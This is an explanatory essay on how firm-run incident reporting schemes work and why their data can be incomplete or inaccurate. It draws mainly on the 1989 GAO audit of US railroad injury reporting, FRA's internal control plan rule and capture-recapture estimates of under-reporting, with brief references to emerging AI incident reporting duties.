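# Incident reporting run by the regulated firm: what makes the data reliable

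## Who runs an incident reporting scheme, and what reliable data means

Incident reporting means recording accidents, injuries and dangerous errors in a standard form and sending the record to someone who can act on it. Governments require or encourage it in most industries where a failure can kill, including railroads, aviation, nuclear power, hospitals and manufacturing. An incident is an event that caused harm or damage, or that meets the threshold in a reporting rule. A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

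In many of these industries, the firm that had the accident is the first to receive the report. Its supervisors hear of the event, its clerks decide whether the reporting rule covers it, and its safety department sends the regulator what the law requires. Regulators use the resulting figures to choose which firms to inspect and to judge whether a rule works, so they depend on records compiled by the firms they inspect. These duties are new to AI developers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted only the European Union, California and New York as having enacted AI-specific reporting obligations by May 2026.

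### Four arrangements

In a firm-run scheme, the regulated firm receives, classifies and stores its own incident reports, even if it must forward some of them. The standard example is the injury log that US employers keep under Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) classed the log as mandatory internal reporting with audit, because at the time employers kept the data and showed them to inspectors on request. In a regulator-run scheme, people report directly to the agency that enforces the rules. In a third-party scheme, reports go first to a body that is neither the employer nor the enforcing regulator, such as NASA for American aviation.

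In an anonymous scheme, even the recipient does not know who sent the report. A firm, a regulator or an outside body could run one. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, compared reporting schemes outside medicine and noted that analysts cannot go back to an anonymous reporter with questions. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in some settings, such as a small site with one engineer on the night shift. Barach and Small still saw a case for it in a scheme's early years, before reporters trust the people who run it. Most of the schemes they described were confidential instead, meaning that the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from the employer and the regulator.

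| Arrangement | Example | Who receives the report | Who knows the reporter's name | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-run | OSHA injury log | The employer | The employer | The employer can discipline the worker; OSHA can cite the employer |
| Regulator-run | Allegations process of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commission | The Commission, in confidence | The Commission, though the scheme offers the reporter immunity |
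| Third-party | Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | NASA, until it strips the name from the record | The aviation regulator, within limits; NASA has no such power |
| Anonymous | MedMARx, a medication-error scheme launched in 1998 | US Pharmacopeia, a standards body | Nobody | Nobody, on the strength of the report alone |

Most industries combine several of these. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, includes the NASA scheme in its list of *Voluntary Safety Programs*. The list also includes a programme in which employees report to a partnership of the airline, the regulator and usually their union, and another that analyses digital flight data. Airlines also audit themselves, and the FAA does not seek civil penalties from those that disclose and correct their own violations under its rules. Hospitals also combine schemes. Staff report inside the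 hospital, many US states require the hospital to pass on the most serious events, and a pharmacist may separately report a medication error to a private scheme.

### From the event to the database

Suppose a warehouse worker hurts her back lifting a crate. For the injury to reach a national database, she must first realise that she is hurt and that the lifting caused it. She must then tell her supervisor. The firm must record the case under the right heading and, where a rule requires it, forward the entry. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, set out a longer version of this chain for the US injury survey, with eight steps after the event itself. Between the steps they placed "filters", a term they took from Australian researchers for partial barriers that let some cases through and hold others back.

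Incidents can be hard to notice. Even doctors miss work-related diseases that take years to appear or look like ordinary illness. Azaroff and colleagues cite a Massachusetts study that identified 14 patients with work-related asthma, only two of whom had been asked about their jobs by their physicians. Automatic monitoring helps with machines and software but misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That percentage covers only incidents that were eventually detected, so it doesn't show how many both people and monitors missed.

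People who notice an event often don't report it. In one survey described by Azaroff and colleagues, more than 85% of 98 employees at several industrial plants had work-related symptoms or injuries, yet fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Because the workers described these problems to the researchers, most of the underreporting must have happened after they noticed them. Fear is one reason, and routine is another. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a qualitative study of front-line practitioners, hospital staff nearly always chose to solve the immediate problem and move on.

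Once a report reaches the firm, someone must decide how to classify it. At a plastics plant that OSHA cited in 1997, the human resources manager counted an injury as recordable only if it needed hospital treatment, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. Managers at a baseball-cap factory logged new injuries together with old ones. Cruder failings are probably more common than these practices. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014) interviewed the people who keep injury records at firms in Washington State and found that 90% did not comply with OSHA's recordkeeping rules (*Exploring the relationship between employer recordkeeping and underreporting in the BLS Survey*). A firm can break a recordkeeping rule and still record every injury, so the 90% figure does not measure the share of injuries left out.

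The last point at which a report can be lost is when the firm forwards it to the regulator. According to the Institute of Medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 235,000 reports of adverse drug reactions a year in the late 1990s, 90% of them from manufacturers. A doctor who had told only the manufacturer relied on that company to tell the agency. US railroads must keep a written internal control plan meant to stop reports from getting lost inside the company.

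The share of events that survives all four steps is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(in the database) = P(noticed) × P(reported | noticed) × P(correctly recorded | reported) × P(forwarded | correctly recorded)

An invented firm has values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, each of which looks respectable. Of 1,000 events, staff notice 800 and report 560. The firm records 504 of those correctly and forwards about 454 to the regulator. The product of the four values is about 0.45, so under-reporting, the share of events meeting the scheme's definition that never appear in its records, is about 55%.

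A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so a firm cannot make up for a failure at one step by excelling at another. If the invented firm perfected both its recording and its forwarding, the share would rise only to 0.56, because staff would still keep quiet about some events and miss others. If only one noticed event in ten led to a report, the share could not exceed 10%, however careful the records office was. The steps also affect one another. A campaign that doubles the number of reports may overwhelm the people who classify them. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) cites a large English hospital whose staff file 30,000 reports a year, and warns that a hospital may lack the time and expertise to analyse so many.

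Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic in reverse. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* estimates the probability that a case passes from each level of the health system to the next, and multiplies the reported cases by the inverse to estimate the true number. For the invented firm, the multiplier would be about 2.2. The method depends on good estimates of these probabilities, and a regulator that sees only the forwarded reports cannot make them or tell where the losses occur. Disease statisticians distinguish under-ascertainment, in which the patient never sees a doctor, from later losses, in which the doctor misdiagnoses the case or fails to report it. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* uses "under-reporting" only for the later losses. The distinction matters in practice because a promise not to punish reporters does not help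 to capture events that nobody noticed.

Cases generally become fewer and more severe at each step of reporting, because a sore wrist is easier to overlook or leave out of a log than a crushed hand. A regulator may therefore have records of nearly all the amputations but hardly any of the strains.

### Four qualities of data

Completeness means that the events are in the data. Accuracy (statisticians often say validity) means that the records describe them correctly, and timeliness refers to how soon the records arrive. Comparability means that two firms, or the same firm in two years, applied the same definitions. Cancer registries have long assessed themselves on these four points, measuring each separately. *The National Cancer Database Conforms to the Standardized Framework*, an evaluation of a large American hospital-based register, found that it held only 73.7% of the country's cancer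 cases from 2016 to 2020, even though hospitals' compliance with deadlines was 92.7%.

Firsthand reports can be sincere but wrong. The FAA observes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Classification errors can also make the data incomplete. For example, if a clerk records a fracture as first aid, it is left out of the count of recordable injuries.

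Comparability receives less attention and is easily lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the US injury figures from employers' logs. It explained in *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* that the logs reflect the employer's understanding of which cases count as well as the year's injuries. OSHA revised its recording requirements in January 2002, so a difference between the 2001 and 2002 figures may be partly due to the new rules. Practice can differ even within one hospital that uses a single piece of reporting software. *Incident reporting systems* compared two divisions of such a hospital and found that general medicine recorded mainly falls and medication errors, while obstetrics and neonatology also had a practice of reporting near misses. For AI, even the definitions are unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database,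 a public collection, accepts near-harm events, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred.

### Why a rising count can be good news

If a firm has 100 incidents in one year and its staff report 30% of them, the regulator receives 30 reports. Suppose that the next year safer equipment cuts incidents to 75, and workers' greater trust in the firm raises the share reported to 60%. The regulator now receives 45 reports, half as many again, even though incidents have fallen by a quarter. Conversely, if incidents rose from 100 to 120 while fear among staff cut the share reported from 50% to 30%, reports would fall from 50 to 36 and the firm would appear to be improving.

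Something like the first case happens whenever a scheme is new. According to the Institute of Medicine, Colorado's hospital programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. Most of that rise probably came from increased reporting, since the state's hospitals are unlikely to have become some sixty times as dangerous.

Growth in the activity also makes a raw count of reports harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that the count combines: how readily people report, how much a technology is used (its "exposure"), and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. They argue that trends are safer to interpret than absolute levels, because a constant bias cancels out in the comparison. That seems right, but the bias changes when a firm adopts a new reporting policy, which is when a regulator most wants to know what changed. The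 FAA is stricter about the voluntary reports that NASA collects, advising that they should not generally be used to establish trends, though it values them for finding hazards.

### Learning and accountability

Whether an incomplete count matters depends on what the scheme is for. One purpose is to learn why things go wrong and stop them from happening again. The other is accountability, which means showing the public and the regulator how a firm has performed and imposing consequences if it has done badly. The Institute of Medicine thought the two purposes were compatible in principle but hard to serve together in practice. The difficulty, according to WHO, is that staff grow fearful and report less when managers use reports mainly to hold people to account.

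The details that make a report useful can also be used to discipline the person who wrote it. A nurse who writes that she confused two similar vials while covering for an absent colleague shows the hospital how to prevent the next error, but also gives it evidence against her. A scheme built for learning therefore keeps the reporter's name confidential, lets her describe events in her own words, and encourages reports of near misses, which Barach and Small put at 3 to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. It can work even if some incidents go unreported, since a single good account may expose a hazard. A scheme built for accountability needs more complete reporting, because a firm that reports half its accidents will look twice as safe as a competitor that has just as many and reports them all. It needs a narrow definition of what to report, standard fields and events that are hard to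 conceal, and it usually names the firm.

Each choice involves trade-offs, and Barach and Small list "sacrificing accountability for information" among the common conflicts in near-miss schemes. The Institute of Medicine rejected this trade-off for deaths and serious injuries, where it considered providers' requests for confidentiality and protection from liability inappropriate. It recommended two separately managed systems, one for mandatory reporting of the most serious events, with results open to the public, and one for voluntary, legally protected reporting of the rest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) addresses the same concern about secrecy in AI. It proposes releasing some incident data publicly, or reporting trends periodically to oversight bodies, when only a small group sees the full details.

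Barach and Small concluded that all reporting is to some extent voluntary, and experts cited by the Institute of Medicine explained that people can avoid making a report even when it is compulsory.

A firm-run scheme usually has to serve both purposes with one set of records. According to a comparison that WHO reprints, other high-risk industries aim to put reporting under a group independent of operations, while health care staff commonly report to their direct supervisor or another operational manager. That supervisor may want to learn from the report, but may also decide whether the person who sent it is promoted. The supervisor's own promotion may depend on a low incident count. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences examined injury records and found that several of the largest US corporations had wilfully under-reported injuries, partly to improve supervisors' performance evaluations.

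## Internal control plans: how US railroads report on themselves

US railroads report their own accidents to the federal government under a law that dates from 1910. Every month, each railroad sends the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the agency that inspects it, a list of the deaths and injuries on its property and the train accidents that did more than a set amount of damage. In 1989 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, compared those reports with the railroads' own files. It found large errors and traced most of them to departments within the same railroad not sharing information. Since January 1997, railroads have had to keep a written internal control plan that sets out how they will make their reports complete and accurate.

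### The 1989 audit

GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989) covered the 1987 reports of five railroads. CSX and Union Pacific were large freight carriers, Amtrak was an intercity passenger railroad, and the Chicago and North Western and the much smaller Chicago, Central and Pacific were regional lines. The Chicago, Central and Pacific could not produce enough records to audit, so the results cover the other four. At each of these, the auditors worked in one or two operating divisions. They pulled files on injuries and accidents that the railroad had decided not to report, and checked them against claims files, which recorded medical treatment and days off work, and repair-shop records, which showed the cost of the damage. An injury was reportable if it needed more than one-time first aid, and an accident if it did more than $5,200 of damage to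 equipment and track. The auditors also checked the details of reported cases.

| Railroad | Unreported injuries that met the reporting rule | Unreported accidents that met the reporting rule | Lost workdays, reported and actual | Equipment damage, reported and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSX | 53 of 409 reviewed | 9 of 21 reviewed | 759 / 2,809 | $0.92m / $1.56m |
| Union Pacific | 6 of 42 | 40 of 480 | 323 / 1,490 | $1.84m / $2.87m |
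| Amtrak | 2 of 46 | 3 of 11 | 373 / 1,401 | $3.73m / $5.57m |
| Chicago and North Western | 0 of 24 | 0 of 20 | 721 / 2,323 | $0.34m / $0.35m |
| Total | 61 of 521 | 52 of 532 | 2,176 / 8,023 | $6.83m / $10.34m |

The totals in the first two columns, 12% and 10%, are the shares of unreported files that should have been reported, not rates of under-reporting. Union Pacific's Illinois and Kansas divisions reported 51 accidents and left out 480, of which 40 were reportable. Those 40 were 8% of the unreported accidents but 44% of the 91 that should have been reported to FRA. The two CSX divisions missed a smaller share of their reportable injuries. They reported 550 and missed 53, or about 9% of the true total.

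The railroads reported severity much less accurately than the number of cases. They left out nearly three-quarters of the lost workdays for 156 reported injuries, giving FRA a total of 2,176 when their own records showed 8,023. FRA counted an injury as severe if it caused at least ten lost workdays. Among 180 reportable injuries at CSX, Union Pacific and Amtrak, FRA's data showed 51 severe cases, while the railroads' files showed 90. The railroads also understated the damage from 171 accidents by $3.5 million, which is 34% of the true cost, or 52% by GAO's method of dividing by the cost they reported.

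Union Pacific's accidents do not fit this pattern, because the accident count was less reliable than the damage figures. This happened because a train accident counts only if its damage reaches a dollar threshold. If a supervisor estimates $4,000 of damage and the repair shop later bills $7,000, the low estimate has kept the accident out of the database.

GAO warned that such errors could distort decisions at FRA, which used lost workdays to estimate the benefits of proposed safety rules. At the average railroad wage of $121 a day, the days missing from those 156 injuries, less than 1% of the injuries reported that year, were worth over $700,000. FRA also used accident and casualty counts to decide where to post inspectors, so a railroad that reported accurately could attract more inspections than one that did not. GAO also said its findings cast doubt on how much safety had improved. FRA's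 administrator had told Congress that accidents fell 31% between 1981 and 1986. The audit cannot settle that point because it covered a single year, and the decline would be misleading only if under-reporting had grown over the period.

### What the claims office knew

GAO concluded that the railroads generally had the right information but that their safety offices, which wrote the reports, failed to collect it. The claims office usually knew more about an injury than the safety office did, because injured employees who wanted compensation had to give it details of their treatment and absence, and the company wanted a thorough record in case of a dispute. CSX and Union Pacific had no procedure requiring the safety office to look at the claims files. Amtrak's divisions had informal cross-checks, but staff did not always carry them out. Amtrak also left 32 injuries out of its reports on an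 accident at Chase, Maryland, apparently by mistake.

Relying on early estimates made this worse. Safety offices estimated lost workdays while people were still off work, and FRA did not require them to correct the estimate later. For damage, they used the figure that supervisors had written down at the scene, although better estimates from the repair shops generally arrived within a day or two. Under the United States Code's *Accidents and Incidents*, a railroad has until 30 days after the end of the month to file, and safety officials told GAO that they generally used the whole period. FRA did require an updated report when actual damage differed "significantly" from the first figure, but it did not define the word. An Amtrak official took it to mean more than $10,000 and a CSX official more than $1,000. Among the sampled reports where the difference exceeded the railroad's own threshold,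 Amtrak had updated one of 13 and CSX none of 18.

The Chicago and North Western did better with simple routines. Its safety office and claims department met once a month to compare their lists of injuries, and a status report 15 days after each injury updated the file. The final report on an accident was due at headquarters after 20 days, by which time the repair shop had priced the damage. Six of the accidents the railroad reported would have fallen below the reporting threshold on the first damage estimate. The railroad also identified all 22 severe injuries among the 37 injuries that GAO checked. However, it reported less than a third of the workdays lost, because it filed before many of the injured had returned to work.

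GAO checked only 24 of the Chicago and North Western's unreported injuries and found no errors. If the railroad's files had been as faulty as those of the other three, a sample of 24 would still have shown no errors about 4% of the time. The damage figures are more persuasive. By GAO's method of calculation, they were 4% too low at the Chicago and North Western and 49% to 69% too low at the others. But the railroad may have differed from the others in more than its procedures, and those other differences could explain its accuracy.

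A comparison within one company avoids that problem, and FRA had made one. When its inspectors reviewed Burlington Northern in March 1987, they found 27 unreported injuries and 1,996 missing workdays, and blamed the lack of any procedure for reconciling safety and claims data. The railroad then linked the two computer systems, and FRA found no further errors when it checked again in February 1988. GAO also reported an estimate by CSX officials that a weekly automated check of claims against safety records, begun in January 1988, had led the railroad to report 5% to 10% more injuries than it would have under its old procedures.

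FRA's 1987 review of Conrail, a large freight railroad in the north-east, suggests that a conflict of interest contributed to underreporting, along with poor procedure. After reviewing 18% of the injury records, FRA projected that Conrail should have reported 2,417 injuries instead of 1,644, so about a third were missing. FRA attributed this partly to a lack of proper separation between the officers responsible for reporting injuries and operations officers who were competing for safety awards. It recommended that reporting staff answer to someone outside the competition.

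GAO's auditors also had no way to find injuries that workers never reported, because the audit started from files the railroads already held. They could find injuries that someone had reported and the company had misclassified.

### From recommendation to rule

Between January 1983 and September 1988, FRA's operating inspectors filed 71,096 inspection reports, of which 3,309 concerned accident and injury records. Those 3,309 inspections mostly found individual mistakes, which the railroad then corrected one at a time. GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1989) recommended that FRA require railroads to have internal control procedures, inspect those procedures and penalise railroads for deficient ones. The audit's follow-up page lists all of its recommendations as implemented, citing steps such as a letter asking railroads to review their procedures, public hearings in May 1990 and more inspection time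 for records. None of these steps required a railroad to have an internal control plan. FRA did not propose that requirement until August 1994 and adopted it in June 1996.

At hearings in November 1994 and January 1995, union representatives described underreporting that GAO's auditors could not have seen. *Railroad Accident Reporting* (1996), a Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) notice that answered objections to the new rule, summarises their testimony. The representatives said some injured employees avoided medical care because they feared discipline. Others thought an injury trivial, kept working, and then hid it when it got worse, since a late report could itself bring an investigation. Employees also asked for treatment that would keep an injury from being reportable to FRA, such as a non-prescription medicine. FRA responded by adding a ban on harassment and intimidation to the internal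 control plans.

The Association of American Railroads, the trade body of the large railroads, objected that FRA had never proposed such a ban and had not shown that intimidation was widespread. It wanted FRA to punish the offenders and leave the rest of the industry alone. FRA replied that the railroads had been represented at the hearings and could have answered the testimony there. This settled the objection about procedure, but the objection about evidence was reasonable, because the unions had described how intimidation worked and nobody had measured how often it happened.

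### The industry's statistical alternative

The association also proposed replacing the plans with a performance standard. Inspectors would sample a railroad's records and judge the railroad by the share of errors, with a target of 99% compliance. The method came from a 1989 US military standard for controlling the quality of a stable process.

FRA rejected the proposal after hiring a statistical firm to examine it. One objection was that the pool of sampled records could dilute the error rate. In Union Pacific's 1987 figures, the 40 missed accidents were 44% of the reportable ones but only about 7.5% of all 531 accident files in the two divisions. A railroad could therefore improve its score by adding trivial cases to the pool. An analyst for the association agreed that the firm's criticism of the sampling was justified and suggested basing the denominator on the previous year's non-reportable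 cases. FRA thought this change made the scheme more complicated without fixing its problems. The firm also calculated that the sampling plan would secure only 97% compliance, and the association conceded that the plan would not achieve 99%.

The most serious objection was that the proposed standard ignored severity. It treated failing to report a minor accident the same as failing to report a disaster, and a railroad that counted its accidents correctly could misstate their seriousness "with impunity". FRA would have found this hard to accept, because the 1989 audit had shown that railroads got severity wrong more often than anything else.

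FRA then argued that its own requirement was also a performance standard, which is hard to accept. An internal control plan sets out steps for the railroad's staff, and a railroad can follow them all without anyone learning what share of its reports is wrong. The industry's proposal, with its flaws fixed, would at least have produced an error rate for each railroad.

The railroads also said repeatedly that the 1989 audit was out of date. By 1996 its data were nine years old, and GAO had noted that CSX, Union Pacific and Amtrak were already changing their procedures. FRA answered that no railroad had offered an independent or internal audit to show that reporting had improved, and that its own inspectors were still finding inaccurate reports. The association said most large railroads already had some form of internal control plan (ICP), but when FRA asked to see them, "not a single railroad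 could produce an ICP", according to the agency's 1996 notice. The exact percentages from 1987 may well have been out of date, but the railroads did not use their own records, which could have proved it.

FRA excused railroads with 15 or fewer employees covered by the limits on working hours, and tourist lines off the national network, from everything in the plan except the harassment policy and its complaint procedure. At such a railroad one or two people do all the recording, so there are no records from different departments to reconcile, but a supervisor can still intimidate an employee.

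### What a plan contains

The regulation, section 225.33 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Internal Control Plans*, 2002), lists ten components of a plan. The plan as a whole must aim at "absolute accuracy". A working example is the *Internal Control Plan* (2016) of the Belt Railway Company of Chicago, a switching railroad, which last updated it in December 2025. The table matches each component to the steps between an event and the regulator's database: someone must notice the event, report it, record it correctly and forward it.

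| Component | Step it protects | Belt Railway's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy of complete reporting and no harassment | Reporting | Anyone who intimidates a colleague faces discipline, up to dismissal |
| 2. Circulation of the policy, complaint procedure, whistleblower protection | Reporting | Employees can use a hotline run by a contractor, or complain to a senior officer |
| 3. Forms or computer system | Recording | FRA's own software, plus forms for the employee and the supervisor |
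| 4. How staff process the forms | Recording and forwarding | The supervisor sends the forms to a captain in the company's police; the reporting officer checks and files them |
| 5. Review of information from safety, claims, medical and other departments | Recording | The general counsel reviews the records once a year |
| 6. Collection of cost data | Recording | Supervisors estimate damage; the reporting officer enters the final estimate |
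| 7. Communication between the reporting office and other departments | Recording and forwarding | A periodic conference call covers reportable and non-reportable incidents |
| 8. Updating before filing, amending afterwards | Recording and forwarding | The reporting officer closes the books each month and asks departments for final costs |
| 9. A named officer to audit reporting at least once a year | Recording and forwarding | The general counsel |
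| 10. A description of who holds relevant information and whom they answer to | Forwarding | A list of departments and managers, with an organisation chart |

Two of the ten components deal with the worker's decision to report, and the other eight with what happens to the information inside the company, where GAO had found the errors. None helps anyone notice an event. Belt Railway's plan removes one of the ambiguities of 1987 by stating that the company will correct a damage figure when the final cost differs from the first estimate by 10% and the difference exceeds FRA's dollar threshold by 10%. The company will also amend its report if an injury becomes reportable within 180 days of the event.

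But most of the components require only a description of the railroad's procedures, which may be weak. Belt Railway's plan does not include the routine that worked best for the Chicago and North Western, a regular comparison of the safety office's list with the claims department's. Its list of units that regularly hold relevant information also includes no claims or medical department. A small company may manage this informally, as Amtrak's divisions tried to do.

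The plan also makes the general counsel, who is director of human resources as well, responsible for maintaining it, receiving complaints of intimidation and carrying out the annual review. Complaints about the general counsel go to the president. The contractor that answers the hotline passes each complaint to the company, which investigates it. The reporting officer belongs to the transportation department and is listed in the plan under the superintendent who heads it. This arrangement resembles the one FRA criticised at Conrail, although nothing in the plan suggests that Belt Railway's managers compete for safety awards. Section 225.33 requires a railroad to name an auditor but does not require the auditor to be independent of the people who write the reports.

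The plan requires employees to report an injury before the end of their shift, a deadline that fits poorly with the testimony from the 1990s. Early reporting gets the facts down while they are fresh, but a worker who learns on the third day that a sore shoulder is a torn tendon has already missed the deadline.

### Penalties for the report and for the plan

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can fine a railroad for filing a false report, and can fine it a second time only if the error arose because staff departed from the internal control plan. Failing to adopt a plan is a separate violation. FRA can also fine individuals who wilfully break the rules, including supervisors who ignore the ban on intimidation. In 1996 it set the fine at $2,500 for having no plan or for an error caused by departing from one, and at $5,000 if the violation was wilful.

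Those sums are not a guide to what a railroad would pay now, because the appendix that contained them is empty and marked "Reserved" in PocketLaw's *Railroad Accidents/Incidents*, an online copy of the regulations. FRA's initial claim is also negotiable, and the agency may reduce it based on a wide variety of mitigating factors, according to the enforcement policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

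FRA argued that railroads would not take their plans seriously without the double penalty, and expected it to make them "extremely careful" in drafting. But because the second penalty applies only when a railroad departs from its own plan, it also gives railroads some reason to promise little. A railroad that commits its staff to a monthly comparison with claims files has twelve chances a year to break its plan, while one that commits them to "open communication" has almost none.

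### How well FRA checks

FRA has the legal authority to check the reports as GAO did. Under section 225.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a railroad must give inspectors access to the relevant medical and claims records, though it may assert legal privilege over some of them and contest a subpoena in court. It must produce the accident records within four business hours of a request. The Association of American Railroads had asked FRA to treat the annual self-audits as privileged too, as a company's internal accident investigations can be in a lawsuit. FRA refused, and railroads must let its inspectors see the latest audit.

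The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Oversight of Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Accident Reporting* (2005) examined how FRA uses these powers for collisions where roads cross the tracks. Railroads must phone a federal emergency centre immediately about the most serious of these collisions. Between May 2003 and December 2004, they failed to phone in 115 (21%) of 543 such collisions, and 116 people died in the collisions they did not phone in. All 115 later appeared in the routine reports within the normal deadline, so the data were complete, but they reached FRA too late for it to decide promptly whether to investigate. FRA officials explained that many victims had died after leaving the scene. In one Tennessee case, an injured 18-year-old driver died soon after reaching hospital, and the railroad never made the call. As with lost workdays in 1987, the railroad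 had classified the event on the first day and not gone back to it.

The inspector general was also concerned about what the reports contained. Railroads blamed motorists for more than 90% of the crossing collisions from 2000 to 2004. FRA investigated nine of the 3,045 collisions in 2004 and did not routinely compare the railroads' accounts with police reports or locomotive recorders. A railroad could report on time and comply fully with its plan without any outsider checking the cause it gave. Two years later, the auditors were still asking for better review of collision records and more use of civil penalties, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA needs to step up crossing safety oversight* (2007).

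Dubey's *FRA Has Taken Steps To Improve Safety Data Reporting* reproduces the inspector general's summary of a later audit, which covered accident reporting as a whole and used 2015 data. Railroads' compliance had improved, but FRA inspectors still identified over 100 violations and more than 1,600 reporting defects in a year with nearly 12,000 reported accidents and incidents. The auditors attributed the defects partly to complicated requirements and a lack of routine training for reporting officers. FRA was auditing the largest railroads every two years, as required, but smaller ones less often than it should. It had no standard procedure or training for these audits, so two inspectors could count different numbers of defects at the same railroad, which makes the totals a poor measure of progress.

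GAO, FRA and the inspector general did not measure a railroad's accuracy before and after it adopted a plan in any of these audits and rulemakings. The plans, better software or FRA's enforcement could have contributed to the improvement noted in the 2015 data, and the inspector general did not say which did. The closest thing to a direct test is still Burlington Northern's clean follow-up in 1988, nine years before the plans became compulsory, but FRA was testing a specific link between two databases. The rule also took effect for the whole industry on the same day, so later researchers have no comparable group of large railroads without plans to compare with those that had them.

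### The 2026 change to the recording deadline

On 31 August 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published *Miscellaneous Amendments to FRA's Accident Reporting Regulations*, part of a review of its rules under two presidential orders on deregulation. The main record-keeping change gives railroads more time to update their internal logs, where they must enter injuries and equipment accidents whether or not these turn out to be reportable to FRA. Railroads used to have seven working days after learning of an event to log it. The amendment, effective 30 days after publication, gives them 15 calendar days, roughly an extra week.

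Three labour organisations opposed the change, arguing that prompt records are more accurate. SMART-TD, which represents transportation workers, said that memories would fade, paperwork would go missing and railroads would have longer to pressure injured employees to stay silent. It thought the extension hypocritical because workers who don't report an injury on the day it happens can expect the company to question their credibility. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen pointed out that FRA had produced no evidence of declining accuracy, and the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, saw no recent evidence that railroads needed more time. The unions also feared that safety information would reach FRA later.

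FRA's answer to that last fear is sound. Railroads do not submit these forms, and inspectors typically see them months or years after the event, so the monthly reports will arrive no later than before. FRA also said that an extra week should not much affect anyone's memory and would help railroads obtain medical records and cost estimates. The old wording, "seven working days", was also ambiguous, because employees work different schedules and the rule did not specify whose working days counted.

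FRA's reply about intimidation is weaker. It reasoned that the deadline runs only from when the railroad learns of an injury, so the worker has already reported it and a longer deadline gives no extra time to prevent the report. But managers can also put pressure on workers after an injury is reported. The testimony that led FRA to ban harassment in 1996 included accounts of workers who, under pressure, asked for milder treatment so that a known injury would not count. Managers now have about a week longer to apply such pressure before the first written entry is due.

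The 1989 audit gives some support to the argument that more time means better data. The Chicago and North Western did well by waiting 15 to 20 days for fuller information, but it used that time to update an existing file. The other railroads in the audit had up to 60 days before their reports were due and still filed their first guesses.

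## How under-reporting is measured, and how large it is

Railroads had recorded the injuries they misclassified, so GAO's auditors could count them. To count events that nobody reported, researchers need evidence from outside the reporting scheme, such as patients' charts, insurance claims or workers' own accounts. They check how many of the events in that evidence also appear in the scheme's records. The result depends on which evidence they choose and what they count as an event. For American workplaces alone, some estimates of the share missed range from 20% to 70%, according to *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own journal.

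### Records, matching and surveys

The most laborious method is for experts to read the original records. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), nurses reviewed the charts of 770 patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The nurses looked for clues such as a note of a fall, and physicians then read the flagged charts and judged whether medical care had harmed the patient. They found harm in 25% of patients. Reviewers can recognise harm that hospital staff overlooked, but they cannot find an event that left no trace in the chart.

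Matching is cheaper, at least for researchers who can get access to the data. They take two databases that should contain the same events and look for the same people in both. If an injury appears in the insurance claims but not in the employer's log, the log missed it. A misspelt name can make one injury look like two, which exaggerates under-reporting.

Surveys of workers can uncover injuries that never reached a doctor or an insurer. The industrial workers in Azaroff and colleagues' review, for example, told researchers about symptoms they had not reported to their employers. In 2005 Smith and colleagues used the National Health Interview Survey, a household survey, to calculate injury rates for private industry. Their rates were 1.4 times the BLS rates, which would mean that BLS missed about 29% of injuries. But respondents decide for themselves whether a bad back came from work, and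 they may misremember when it started.

### Capture–recapture

Matching two databases reveals what each has missed that the other contains. Capture–recapture goes further and estimates how many events are missing from both. The name comes from biologists, who catch some fish, mark them, release them and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. For injuries, the estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

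where n1 and n2 are the numbers of events in the two sources, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. If an injury's presence in one source has no bearing on its chance of being in the other, then the share of the second source's events that the first also contains, m/n2, is a fair estimate of the first source's share of all events, n1/N. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for N gives the formula.

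*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared the national injury register with the records of the insurer AFA. The register held 70,063 injuries, AFA held 44,075, and 31,189 were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 70,063 × 44,075 / 31,189, or about 99,010 injuries. The two sources together contained 82,949 different injuries, so about 16,000 were in neither. The register had missed about 29% of the estimated total. After adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth, the researchers estimated that 13,522 injuries were missing from both sources.

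If the sources are not independent, the formula gives too low a total when they tend to contain the same events and too high a total when they tend to contain different ones. Suppose that 1,000 injuries occur, and a firm's log contains 600 of them and an insurer's records contain 500. With independent sources, about 300 injuries would appear in both, and the formula would give the correct total of 1,000. If serious injuries tend to reach both sources, the overlap might be 400, which lowers the estimate to 750. If employers tend to treat an insurance claim as a substitute for an entry in the log, the overlap might be only 200, which raises the estimate to 1,500.

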